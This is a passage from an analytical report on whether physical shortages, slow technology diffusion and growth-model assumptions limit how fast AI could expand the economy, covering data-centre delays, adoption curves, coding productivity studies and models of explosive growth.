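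Other projects are late because they were never realistic. One company announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with the first 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no sign of construction. Another company was still looking for customers when it announced a 400 MW site in Texas that was supposed to start operating within a year. First-time developers account for almost half of the planned American capacity, according to The Week.

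Money has become scarcer during 2026, which complicates the test. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four large companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value on 29 October, its shares' largest ever fall. Higher interest rates have also made borrowing harder for the smaller firms that rent capacity to Microsoft. Microsoft hasn't said why its rented capacity was late, so the cause could be a shortage of equipment, cash or both.

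All of these causes can delay a building, but they have different remedies. More factories would relieve an equipment shortage within a few years, but would not help a developer who has been refused a permit or has no customers. A delay from any cause supports the weaker claim that deployment is slower than invention, but only delays caused by physical shortages support the claim that scarce inputs are responsible.

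### Capacity kept growing

CBRE found that the supply of data-centre space in North America grew by 36% in 2025 (Construction Owners, *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown*, 2026). The amount under construction at the end of the year was nearly 6% lower than a year before, which looked like the start of a slowdown. By August 2026, however, CBRE was reporting record construction for the first half of the year (Vincent, 2026). Only 1.4% of the space in the main American markets was vacant, so demand was still outpacing supply.

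Microsoft opened 24 data centres in the third quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. In its largest regions, it also cut the time between receiving new equipment and switching it on by about 20% from the previous quarter. According to 鲍's *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会*, Amazon's chief executive said that his company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds (over two million a year) and that customers take the capacity almost at once.

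Companies have found several ways around the grid. Data centres with some or all of their power on site make up less than a tenth of the projects that Wang tracks but nearly half of the announced capacity. Most of this capacity has not been built, and Project Jupiter is an example of what can go wrong. Meta is instead paying for a dedicated power plant that the utility Entergy will run.

Imports have helped too. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Chinese manufacturers are quietly supplying some of the scarcest electrical equipment, sometimes through American intermediaries, and that this trade grew considerably over the past year. They think xAI probably uses Chinese transformers. A shortage in one country can therefore be much less severe worldwide, provided governments allow the trade.

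AI models also kept improving, and the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about their previous rate. This is limited evidence that construction delays don't slow AI progress, because companies trained the models of 2026 in data centres they had already finished. Any slowdown in training from late buildings would appear later. Companies can also protect training by giving customers less computing capacity.

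The limit could tighten as the boom continues. The property firm JLL expects builders to add nearly 100 GW of data-centre capacity worldwide between 2026 and 2030, according to Area Development's *2026 data center outlook* (2026). That would double total capacity in five years, growing it by about 15% a year. AI computing capacity could not keep doubling every seven months on that much power unless chips became far more efficient or AI took over much of the space that other computing uses now.

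### From late buildings to slower growth

Since 2024, shortages have raised costs and delayed projects in data-centre construction. It is much harder to show that these shortages slowed AI's effect on the wider economy, because that depends on what the missing computers would have been used for.

Suppose AI capacity would double every year without delays, but every new data centre opens six months late, which is roughly the delay Microsoft expects for its missing capacity. The world would always have about 29% less AI capacity than if the data centres had opened on time, but capacity would still double every year because the delay is constant.

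The lost output also looks small so far. Amazon's and Microsoft's main cloud businesses together took in about $79 billion in the third quarter, or $317 billion a year. If removing the delay made up a 29% shortfall in these sales, they would rise by 41%, or $130 billion a year. That is about 0.4% of American GDP, and it overstates lost AI sales because many customers use these clouds for ordinary computing and many are abroad. The services may be worth much more to customers than they pay, but nobody has measured by how much.

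The early shortages matter more than the lost sales for forecasts of an industrial explosion. Spending equal to a few per cent of one country's GDP was enough to fill the order books of the world's main transformer makers for years. Trying to expand the whole economy at once would cause many such shortages. The planner in Binder's transition model would have started on the transformer factories in time, but real firms lack that foresight. But robots didn't build any of these data centres or factories, so the boom is weak evidence of how fast an automated economy could expand.

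A better test will come around 2028, when several of the transformer and turbine factories now being built should open. If waits for this equipment then shrink while data-centre construction keeps growing, the shortage was a temporary lack of factories. If the waits keep lengthening, the case for a lasting physical limit will be much stronger.

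## Diffusion: how technologies spread and what slows them

A finished data centre raises output only if people use the AI models it runs. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households, has often taken decades, and some researchers expect the same of AI. A shortage of equipment can slow diffusion, but so can habit, inexperience and the law, and building more factories would not remove those other obstacles.

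### The S-shaped curve

The share of people who use a new technology usually grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off once most potential users have it. Researchers often describe this path with the logistic formula

P(t) = C / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))).

P(t) is the share of users in year t, C is the ceiling that adoption eventually reaches, and m is the year when adoption reaches half of C. The rate parameter b sets how steep the curve is.

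If everyone eventually adopts, the ratio of users to non-users grows at the rate b. The ratio rises 81-fold between 10% adoption, when there is one user for every nine non-users, and 90%, when there are nine users for every non-user. That takes ln(81)/b years, or about 4.4/b, which is 22 years when b is 0.2 and a little over four when b is 1. With b at 0.2, a technology also needs 12 years to get from 1% to 10%, so it can grow by about a fifth every year for more than a decade and still have few users.

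*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), the classic study of diffusion, fitted logistic curves to the use of hybrid corn seed in different American states and farming districts. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Hybrid corn*, the curves explained at least 98% of the variation in the data. Areas differed in when adoption started, how fast it rose and where it levelled off. Griliches attributed the differences in speed and ceiling at least partly to how much farmers stood to gain from switching.

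Late starts had more to do with supply. Each hybrid suits only certain growing conditions, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area, and seed producers then had to set up business there. Griliches attributed both delays to differences in how profitable each area was to enter. Farmers in a late-starting district may have been willing to plant hybrid corn before anyone sold it there.

Griliches (1960) found the same S-shape for combines, corn pickers, balers and forage harvesters. Farmers buy seed every year but keep a combine for many years, and adoption of both followed the same curve, so we can't tell from its shape whether farmers were waiting for old equipment to wear out. Griliches later wrote that time was "essentially exogenous" in his logistic curve, meaning that the formula has adoption rise over time without explaining why.

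### Late arrival and light use

The timing of adoption varies much more between countries than between farming districts. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with newer technologies spreading faster. *How do new technologies diffuse* extends the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital and energy ones, and finds an average lag of 41 years across 139 countries.

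These averages are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread in rich countries. They include many developing countries that got the railway or the telephone long after everybody else. The lag also measures only when a technology arrives, and anyone with an internet connection can already use an AI model.

How much people use a technology is separate from when it arrives. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) distinguishes the two in data on 25 technologies. On a graph of use over time, late arrival shifts a country's curve to the right, and light use shifts it down. For landline calls, according to *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, the curves for countries as different as Japan and Burkina Faso look roughly like the same curve shifted sideways and vertically. *How do new technologies diffuse* reports that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as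 advanced economies do.

After a technology reaches a country, its use there can lag decades behind its use elsewhere. In 1990 Uruguay used electricity about as intensively as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a much shorter lag of 13 years.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't follow an S-shaped logistic curve once the data include how much each user uses them. A logistic curve levels off at a ceiling, such as 100% of farmers planting hybrid corn, but there is no such ceiling on the number of phone calls. The curve is therefore a reasonable guide to how many firms will try AI, but a much worse guide to how much they will eventually use it.

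### Waiting for old equipment to wear out

Physical scarcity slows diffusion most directly when a new technology has to replace durable equipment. Suppose 5% of machines wear out each year and firms replace each one with a new type. After n years, 0.95^n of the old machines are left, so half are gone after about 13.5 years and 90% after 45. Buildings wear out more slowly, at 2 to 4% a year in Binder's data, so replacing half of them takes 17 to 34 years.

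Owners may also scrap a machine before it wears out if buying and running a new one costs less than running the old one. Suppose an old machine uses $6 of labour and energy per part. A new machine uses $4, but its price adds $3 per part, for a total of $7. An owner who has already paid for the old machine will keep it. If the new machine used only $2 of labour and energy, its total cost would be $5 per part, and the owner would save money by replacing the old machine at once.

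Firms can scrap machines early only if manufacturers can supply the replacements. To replace half of the stock in three years, machine makers would have to deliver about 18% of it each year, three and a half times the usual 5%. This is an ordinary shortage of manufacturing capacity, and the remedy is to build more factories that make machines.

Growth speeds up the shift to new machines, because they go into new factories as well as replacing old equipment. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, new machines make up half of the stock after 8.6 years. If the stock doubled every year, they would make up half after 11 months. Old equipment could therefore slow the start of an industrial explosion but have little effect on its later stages.

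### The electric factory

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used the history of electrification to explain why measured productivity was growing disappointingly slowly even though computers were spreading quickly. In a longer version, David (1989) warned that the analogy had many limits if taken too literally.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025, Knight First Amendment Institute) summarizes Paul David's findings on electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, dynamos were widespread but their benefits did not show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners had found that electricity alone saved them little.

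A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor left everything else as it was. The large gains came after owners rearranged the factory around the flow of production. They then had to work out new ways of supervising, hiring and training people, mostly by trial and error.

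Some of this delay was physical. If firms replaced buildings as they wore out, at 2 to 4% a year, between a fifth and nearly half of the original ones would still have been standing after 40 years. But a free new factory in 1885 wouldn't have solved the problem, because nobody yet knew how to lay it out. Old buildings and missing knowledge are hard to separate neatly as causes of the 40-year delay, since owners learned about new layouts largely by building them.

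A rough test is to ask whether a delay would end if equipment were free and available at once:

| Cause of delay | Example | Would free equipment end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Old equipment still works | Steam-era factories | Yes |
| The product doesn't suit local needs | Hybrid corn in late-starting districts | No, breeding took time |
| People have to learn | Trial and error with factory layouts | Partly, because they could try more |
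| The organisation has to change | New hiring and supervision | No |
| Regulation | Approval of medical devices | No |
| Liability | Doctors' fear of malpractice suits | No |

### The productivity J-curve

A useful technology can look like a failure for years because firms are still reorganising to use it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

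Suppose 100 employees make 100 units a year. Their firm buys an AI system and asks ten of them to redesign procedures and train their colleagues. Output drops to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%. Those ten are producing something valuable, but official statistics mostly don't count better procedures and trained staff as output. When they finish, they return to production, and the 100 employees now make 120 units a year. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 90 to 120, although the firm is only 20% more productive than at the start.

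Measured productivity dips and then rises above its old level, roughly in the shape of a J. The statistics first understate the gains because they leave out the investment, and later overstate them because they count the return on that investment as an improvement that required none.

Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* describes the same dip in the early years of business computing. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, which restates David's argument, adds that firms often have to wait for related inventions before a new technology shows up in measured productivity.

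The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. A worthless technology would also cause a dip while firms wasted time on it, so a dip alone doesn't show that a boom is coming. Researchers would have to measure the hidden investment separately to tell the two cases apart. In the example, the scarce input during the dip is employees' time, which more chips or copper wouldn't increase.

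### AI as a normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, gives the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They expect it to take that long even if AI models improve arbitrarily fast, because each stage between an invention and its economic effect can only happen so quickly.

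The first three columns below draw on their essay and on the examples in Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*; the last column applies the test for physical scarcity.

| Stage | Example | What slows it | Physical part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas; computing is expensive | Chips |
| Innovation (products) | AI code editor | Products need testing in real use; firms don't write down much of what they know | Some, where tests need vehicles or patients |
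| Early adoption | People making simple apps | Habits change slowly; users have to learn the risks | Very little |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Some, where buildings have to change too |

Self-driving cars are their main example of slow product development. By playing against itself, the program AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any person. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but development took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could expand testing only a little at a time.

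A hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows why careful buyers wait. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

The essay argues that the stages will hold each other back. Developers can't learn what to fix until people use a product, and many of those people won't adopt it until enough has been fixed. With electricity, computers and the internet, this back-and-forth took several decades. The argument rests on these three or four precedents, and the essay doesn't calculate how long each stage should take for AI.

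Most of these limits would remain even if chips, metal and energy were unlimited. *AI as Normal Technology* supports the weaker claim that deployment will be slower than invention, but gives little support to scarcity as the explanation. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that earlier technologies had already made fast, while the real bottlenecks persist because of regulation or other outside constraints. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

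### Can AI get around the slow parts?

The most detailed published reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. The paper argues that the sepsis tool belongs to an older kind of AI, which a hospital had to buy, connect to its systems and train its staff to use. With a chatbot, a doctor can type in a treatment plan and ask what is missing. The paper calls fitting such AI into a job "near-trivial" because it is general and in some ways resembles a person, much as a lawyer needs no new procedures to consult a paralegal.

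If so, AI could do much of the integration work that slowed earlier technologies. It could read a firm's files, connect its software and teach its employees. In May 2026 Google said that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92, apparently from a single prompt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues accept this as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help (*Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, 2026). But the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and Google didn't disclose how many attempts it took to write the prompt. Explaining exactly what the system should do may have been a large part of the job. A firm that wanted AI to reorganise its accounts department would also have to explain exactly what it wanted, which would be harder because much of how the department works isn't written down.

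Another objection is that slow firms don't matter if fast ones replace them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a scenario in which everyone else loses out to nimble start-ups, lightly regulated countries and firms that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws. The AI Futures Project likewise expects the most aggressive adopters to determine how quickly AI is adopted.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that regulation, liability and customers' fears apply to newcomers as well. They point out that Waymo, the most cautious of four self-driving companies, is also the most successful. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. These cases are good evidence about products that can kill people, but they don't apply to, say, a three-person bookkeeping start-up that relies heavily on AI.

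Physical capital limits new firms more than either side of this exchange acknowledges. A new steelmaker can't displace a slow competitor until it has built a steelworks, whereas a new bookkeeping firm needs little more than an internet connection. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where firms have to build robots or refit factories, though it expects AI to help overcome them.

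The deepest disagreement is about how good AI will become. The AI Futures Project expects AI to improve itself until it can influence bureaucracies and learn from far less experience, much as teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement can't remove obstacles outside the AI system, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the fair point that AI may not keep behaving like earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first.

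### First use and heavy use

Both sides claim the adoption data support them, mostly because they count different things. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, so the comparison exaggerates how keen people were to use AI.

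ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and, apparently, 200 million a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor take the slowdown as a sign that the people curious about it had already signed up. But doubling in a year is still fast. Early in a logistic curve, it implies a growth rate b of at least 0.7 per year. At a rate of 0.7, adoption would go from 10% to 90% in about six years.

The implied speed depends enormously on the question. Two figures from the dispute, put through the logistic formula with a ceiling of 100%, give very different results:

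| Measure | Change in one year | Implied b | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal professionals who use AI | 19% to 79% | 2.8 | 1.6 years |
| Doctors who ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis | 11% to 12% | 0.1 | 45 years |

Neither row is a forecast. Surveys taken a year apart may reach different people, and rounding alone could greatly change the second figure. The AI Futures Project cites another survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which is hard to reconcile with 12% unless the questions were very different.

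Time spent is also an imperfect measure. The AI Futures Project notes that Amazon has transformed shopping even though people spend only a few minutes a week on it. It also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, so at least some workers have done more than try it once.

Sometimes a change to the product is enough to speed up adoption. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its slower but more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. When GPT-5 introduced automatic model selection, use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as companies doing the hard work of product design. It also shows that, unlike Edison with factory owners, one company can change what hundreds of millions of people use with a single update.

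### More code, few more releases

Programmers use AI more heavily than almost anyone, so software should be the best place to see what happens after AI diffuses. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million contributions by 170,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that the country's lead over other countries is modest and shrinking.

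*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

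Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the same developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but total downloads didn't rise.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which makes them strong complements. If, for illustration, the two start with equal weights in the CES formula, unlimited AI coding could raise output by at most 26%, and a 180% increase in AI coding would already raise it by 24%. These figures are close to the 30% that the study found. Faster coding tools would add little more until the human steps also sped up.

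It is hard to measure what happens after developers propose code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) counts the changes proposed at a company that gave its developers a "2x" mandate for AI, but the researchers had no record of which features the company shipped. Among changes made after the mandate with titles clear enough to classify, the share that were repairs was 8 percentage points higher for those marked as AI-assisted than for unmarked ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites research in which an initial gain in development speed came with a lasting rise in the complexity of the code that has to be maintained.

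These results favour Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the present. Programmers adopted the tools quickly and used them heavily, but output rose much less than coding. However, the study can't count software that firms write for themselves and never publish, and its σ comes from tools whose work people still had to check. An AI system that could reliably review and test code would remove part of the bottleneck, but users would still have limited time for apps.

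None of the shortages in this case are of chips, metals or electricity.

### From slow adoption to slow growth

Suppose full use of AI would eventually double output. On a logistic curve, the growth this adds peaks at the halfway point, at

ln(2) × b/4.

With b at 0.2, AI would add at most about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, and with b at 1, at most about 17. Slow diffusion of a single technology can therefore prevent explosive growth even without a shortage of materials. But even in the slow case, growth at its peak would be more than double its historical rate of 2%.

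When inventions keep arriving, a constant delay in their spread postpones growth without lowering its eventual rate. If a new technology appeared every year and each eventually raised output by 5%, growth after a few decades would be about 5% a year whether each took five or 22 years to spread.

This assumes that firms can absorb any number of new technologies at once. If each one needs the same managers to reorganise work around it and the same inspectors to approve it, firms can adopt only a limited number each year, however many AI invents. That would limit the rate of growth itself, as long as those jobs need people.

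## Growth models: why their forecasts differ

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from less than 0.1 percentage point of extra productivity growth a year to an economy that doubles every year. Part of the gap arises because the lowest figures are for AI much like today's over the next ten years, while the highest are for an economy in which machines can already do every task, so both could be correct. But forecasts for highly automated economies also differ widely, mostly because of differences in a few assumptions.

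### Adding up the tasks

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). When a technology makes some tasks slightly cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly

(those tasks' share of GDP) × (the fraction of their cost that firms save).

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks. He assumes that within ten years firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks, which amount to 4.6% of the economy. In experiments, AI cut the labour cost of such tasks by about 27%. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so the total saving on each task is about 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

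In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel question some of these numbers. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel's estimate is 0.7 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. Moderate differences in three inputs can produce a gap that large, even under the same theory. For example, the same multiplication would give 0.7 points if AI could help with 44% of tasks, firms used it for half of those and the saving was 32%. These aren't Aghion and Bunel's own inputs.

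The formula can't produce explosive growth. Even if AI did every task at no cost, the formula would give a one-off gain of 100%. It works only for small changes, and it leaves out AI that speeds up research or builds more machines.

### Machines that replace workers

In Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), machines can take over most jobs. At first they are expensive and do only the work where their advantage over people is greatest. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation*, growth in Hanson's model rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, roughly the rate at which he expected computing capacity to improve. Output then doubles every two years instead of every 16.

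Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, also take from Hanson the point that full automation doesn't require cheap machines, because rising wages eventually make even expensive ones worth buying. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs $100 an hour and the average wage is $30. If wages grow by 2% a year, the robot becomes worthwhile after about 61 years. If its cost also falls by 10% a year, it becomes worthwhile in less than ten years.

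In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model technology that automates steadily more complex tasks. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, machines eventually do all of it and wages collapse, but wages may rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain.

Wages can also fall before automation is complete. If firms automate tasks faster than the economy accumulates capital, too many workers compete for the remaining tasks. Korinek and Suh also consider scarce inputs that nobody can reproduce, which could hold back growth and make wages fall further.

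GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI published in 2025, ties automation to compute. More chips and better software allow larger training runs, which let AI do more kinds of tasks. The compute used to run the trained models determines how much of that work AI can do. A planner divides output between consumption and several kinds of investment, including factories, chips and research.

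GATE includes adjustment costs, so its planner can't turn money into data centres immediately. But the planner, like Binder's, has perfect foresight. The adjustment costs slow growth and the foresight speeds it up, so GATE's forecasts aren't necessarily conservative.

### Automation that feeds on itself

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a loop in which production generates data, firms train AI on the data, and the better AI takes over more production. In the first case, where capital is fixed, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, but more and more slowly. If the share fell in proportion to 1/t, for example, it would halve between years 10 and 20, but the next halving would take until year 40. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people do them more cheaply because compute is expensive and AI isn't yet efficient enough.

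When Farboodi and colleagues let the economy accumulate capital, output becomes infinite at a finite date, even if tasks are strong complements, extra data helps less and less, and machines wear out quickly. Data never wears out in the model, and it both improves existing automation and makes new automation possible. The result is a proof that the explosion occurs eventually, so it gives little guidance about the next few decades.

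*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% improvement in software, and chips work the same way. If neither sector affects the other, progress in each dies out, because the 0.6% leads to 0.36%, then 0.22%, and so on. Now suppose that a 1% improvement in either sector also adds 0.5% to the other. A 1% improvement in both then leads to another 1.1% in both, then 1.21%, so progress accelerates.

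Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, that assumes full automation of software research and automation of 5% of the work in other sectors. Simulated output becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Like the infinite income in Jones and Tonetti's model, this result can't be a literal forecast.

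### The models side by side

The table includes a calculation by Erdil and Besiroglu in which the economy invests in AI workers as well as ordinary capital.

| Model | Tasks automated | σ | How capital grows | Fixed resource? | Adjustment costs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 5% in ten years | Hardly matters | Not part of the TFP estimate | No | No | Under 0.1 point of extra TFP growth a year |
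| Aghion and Bunel | Larger gains from the same method | Hardly matters | Not part of the TFP estimate | No | No | 0.7 points of extra TFP growth a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | 81% in 2023, then rising slowly | 0.3 | A fifth of output invested | No | No | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pattern | Rising much faster | 0.3 | A fifth of output invested | No | No | Nearly 10% growth by 2040 |
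| Korinek and Suh | All, or never quite all | Below 1 | Through saving | In one variant | No | Depends on whether automation is complete |
| Hanson | Most jobs | 1 | Through saving, as computers get cheaper | Yes | No | Growth rises from 4.3% to about 40% |
| GATE | Rises with compute | Below 1 | A planner chooses | No | Yes | Explosive growth possible |
| Farboodi and colleagues | Approaches 100% | Can be far below 1 | Through saving | No | No | Infinite output at a finite date |
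| Davidson and colleagues | All software research, 5% elsewhere | Bottlenecks considered | Output also funds research | No | No | Infinite output within six years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, AI workers | 100% | 1 | A fifth of output invested | No | Delays tested separately | About 30% growth |
| Binder | 100% | 0 | All output reinvested | Ore gets poorer | Construction lags | Output doubles in 1.2 years |

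The elasticity of substitution, σ, is a poor predictor of how much growth a model forecasts. In Binder's model, industries can't replace one input with another at all, yet the economy grows far faster than in Jones and Tonetti's. A low σ slows growth much more when the scarce input is human labour, which the economy can't quickly increase, than when it is machinery that the economy can build more of.

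### Two assumptions, changed one at a time

Whether automation becomes complete and how quickly the economy can build capital account for much of the spread. A simple model based on one in Trammell and Korinek shows why. Let output be

Y = A × K^α,

with the supply of labour and land fixed. A grows by 1% a year, and α is capital's share of income. While production still needs people, α is about a third. With full automation, capital earns everything except the 5% that goes to land, so α is 0.95. Long-run growth is

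(growth of A) / (1 − α),

which gives 1.5% a year in the first case and 20% in the second.

How long the economy takes to reach those rates depends on how fast it builds capital. With ordinary capital-building, it saves 20% of output and starts with capital worth three years' output. With fast building, it saves 50% and starts with capital worth a year and a half's output. Capital wears out at 5% a year in both cases. The annual growth rates, compounding continuously, are:

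| Automation | Capital-building | At the start | After 10 years | After 50 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Ordinary | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Incomplete | Fast | 10.4% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Complete | Ordinary | 2.6% | 3.2% | 5.9% | 20% |
| Complete | Fast | 27.9% | 26.7% | 23.7% | 20% |

Fast building without full automation causes a boom that mostly fades within ten years, because each extra machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. Full automation with ordinary building eventually produces 20% growth, but growth is still below 10% after a century. Only the two together produce explosive growth within a decade.

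The last stage of automation also affects growth disproportionately. Long-run growth would be 20% a year if capital earned 95% of income, but 5% if it earned 80%. These results assume a σ of 1. If σ were below 1 and some tasks always needed people, extra capital would add even less to growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation shows how much the cost of capital matters even when automation is complete. They find that growth exceeds 30% if an AI system that can replace a worker costs less than

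s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the share of output the economy saves. Their central estimate of the cost is $15,000, so a saving rate of 20% is just enough. At ten times that cost, their formula implies growth of only about 6%. They add that computing costs have been halving roughly every two and a half years, so a tenfold difference in cost might delay explosive growth by about eight years. But the estimate covers only compute, and many jobs also need a robot.

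### What the models leave out

The models by Jones and Tonetti, Farboodi and colleagues, and Davidson and colleagues include neither construction lags nor natural resources. Hanson's model includes a fixed resource but no construction lags. GATE includes adjustment costs but no land or ore. Each omission leads a model to overstate growth, but by very different amounts.

Leaving out lags distorts the fastest forecasts most, because the same delay slows a fast-growing economy more. In the simple model with full automation and fast building, a one-year lag would cut the initial growth of capital from 28% a year to about 22%. With building at ordinary speed, the same lag would cut it only from 1.7% to 1.6%.

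Leaving out natural resources also matters less for the slow forecasts. An economy that grows by 2.5% a year takes 93 years to grow tenfold, which leaves plenty of time to find substitutes for copper.

The slow forecasts aren't evidence of physical scarcity. Acemoglu's estimate is low because he expects firms to use AI profitably for few tasks within ten years, and Jones and Tonetti's is low because people remain essential in their model. Adding limits on ore or delays in construction would lower both estimates slightly. Acemoglu's most important omissions, AI that does research and robots that build robots, would probably raise his.

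### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output in a year is more than 30% above its previous peak. They assess nine reasons why AI might not cause this. In their judgement, five are unlikely to prevent it:

- regulation
- inputs that the economy can't accumulate quickly
- slow automation
- difficulty in getting AI to do reliably what people want
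- growth that official statistics fail to record

They consider the other four very unlikely to prevent it: unexpectedly difficult research, people's preference for services from other people, the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth, and fundamental physical limits.

They first use history to estimate the risk that a scarce input will become a bottleneck. Economic growth has become about 30 times faster since the agricultural era, and by their count one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped growing fast enough to keep up. From that record, a standard rule for estimating the probability of rare events gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth becomes another ten times faster. After looking at particular inputs, they lower their estimate to well below 40%, which is reasonable because a single past bottleneck is weak evidence about the next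 one.

Land is one of those inputs. Buildings and cities cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, though much of the rest is farmland or forest. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that land and energy leave room for output to grow at least a hundredfold, even without better efficiency, and that this allows explosive growth if the move to full automation takes 20 years or less. But a hundredfold rise spread evenly over 20 years is only 26% a year, so growth would have to be uneven to pass 30%.

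They also calculate that, given their estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, feedback between research and output accelerates growth as long as a 1% increase in all the inputs that the economy can accumulate raises output by more than 0.68%. If σ is 1, fixed inputs would have to earn at least 32% of income to stop the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%.

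That margin could shrink quickly if resources are hard to replace. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, the resource's share of income would rise from 5% to 32% once the economy had about nine times as much of every other input. Growth would continue beyond that point, but research could no longer keep accelerating it without resource-saving technology.

On capital, Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% at its peak. Explosive growth would need only twice that peak rate, and AI would help. The comparison shows that very fast construction is possible, but China could copy existing technology and buy machines and ore from countries that were growing slowly. The whole world couldn't do that at once.

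### Why slow automation may not keep growth slow

Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow automation one of the more convincing objections to explosive growth. General-purpose robots, for example, might need far more compute and data than office software and so arrive decades later. But if tasks are complements, automating them at a steady pace concentrates growth near the end. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, machines do automated tasks in unlimited quantities, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If firms automate one percentage point of all tasks each year, output grows by 2% a year at the start, 4% when half the tasks are left and 20% when a tenth are left.

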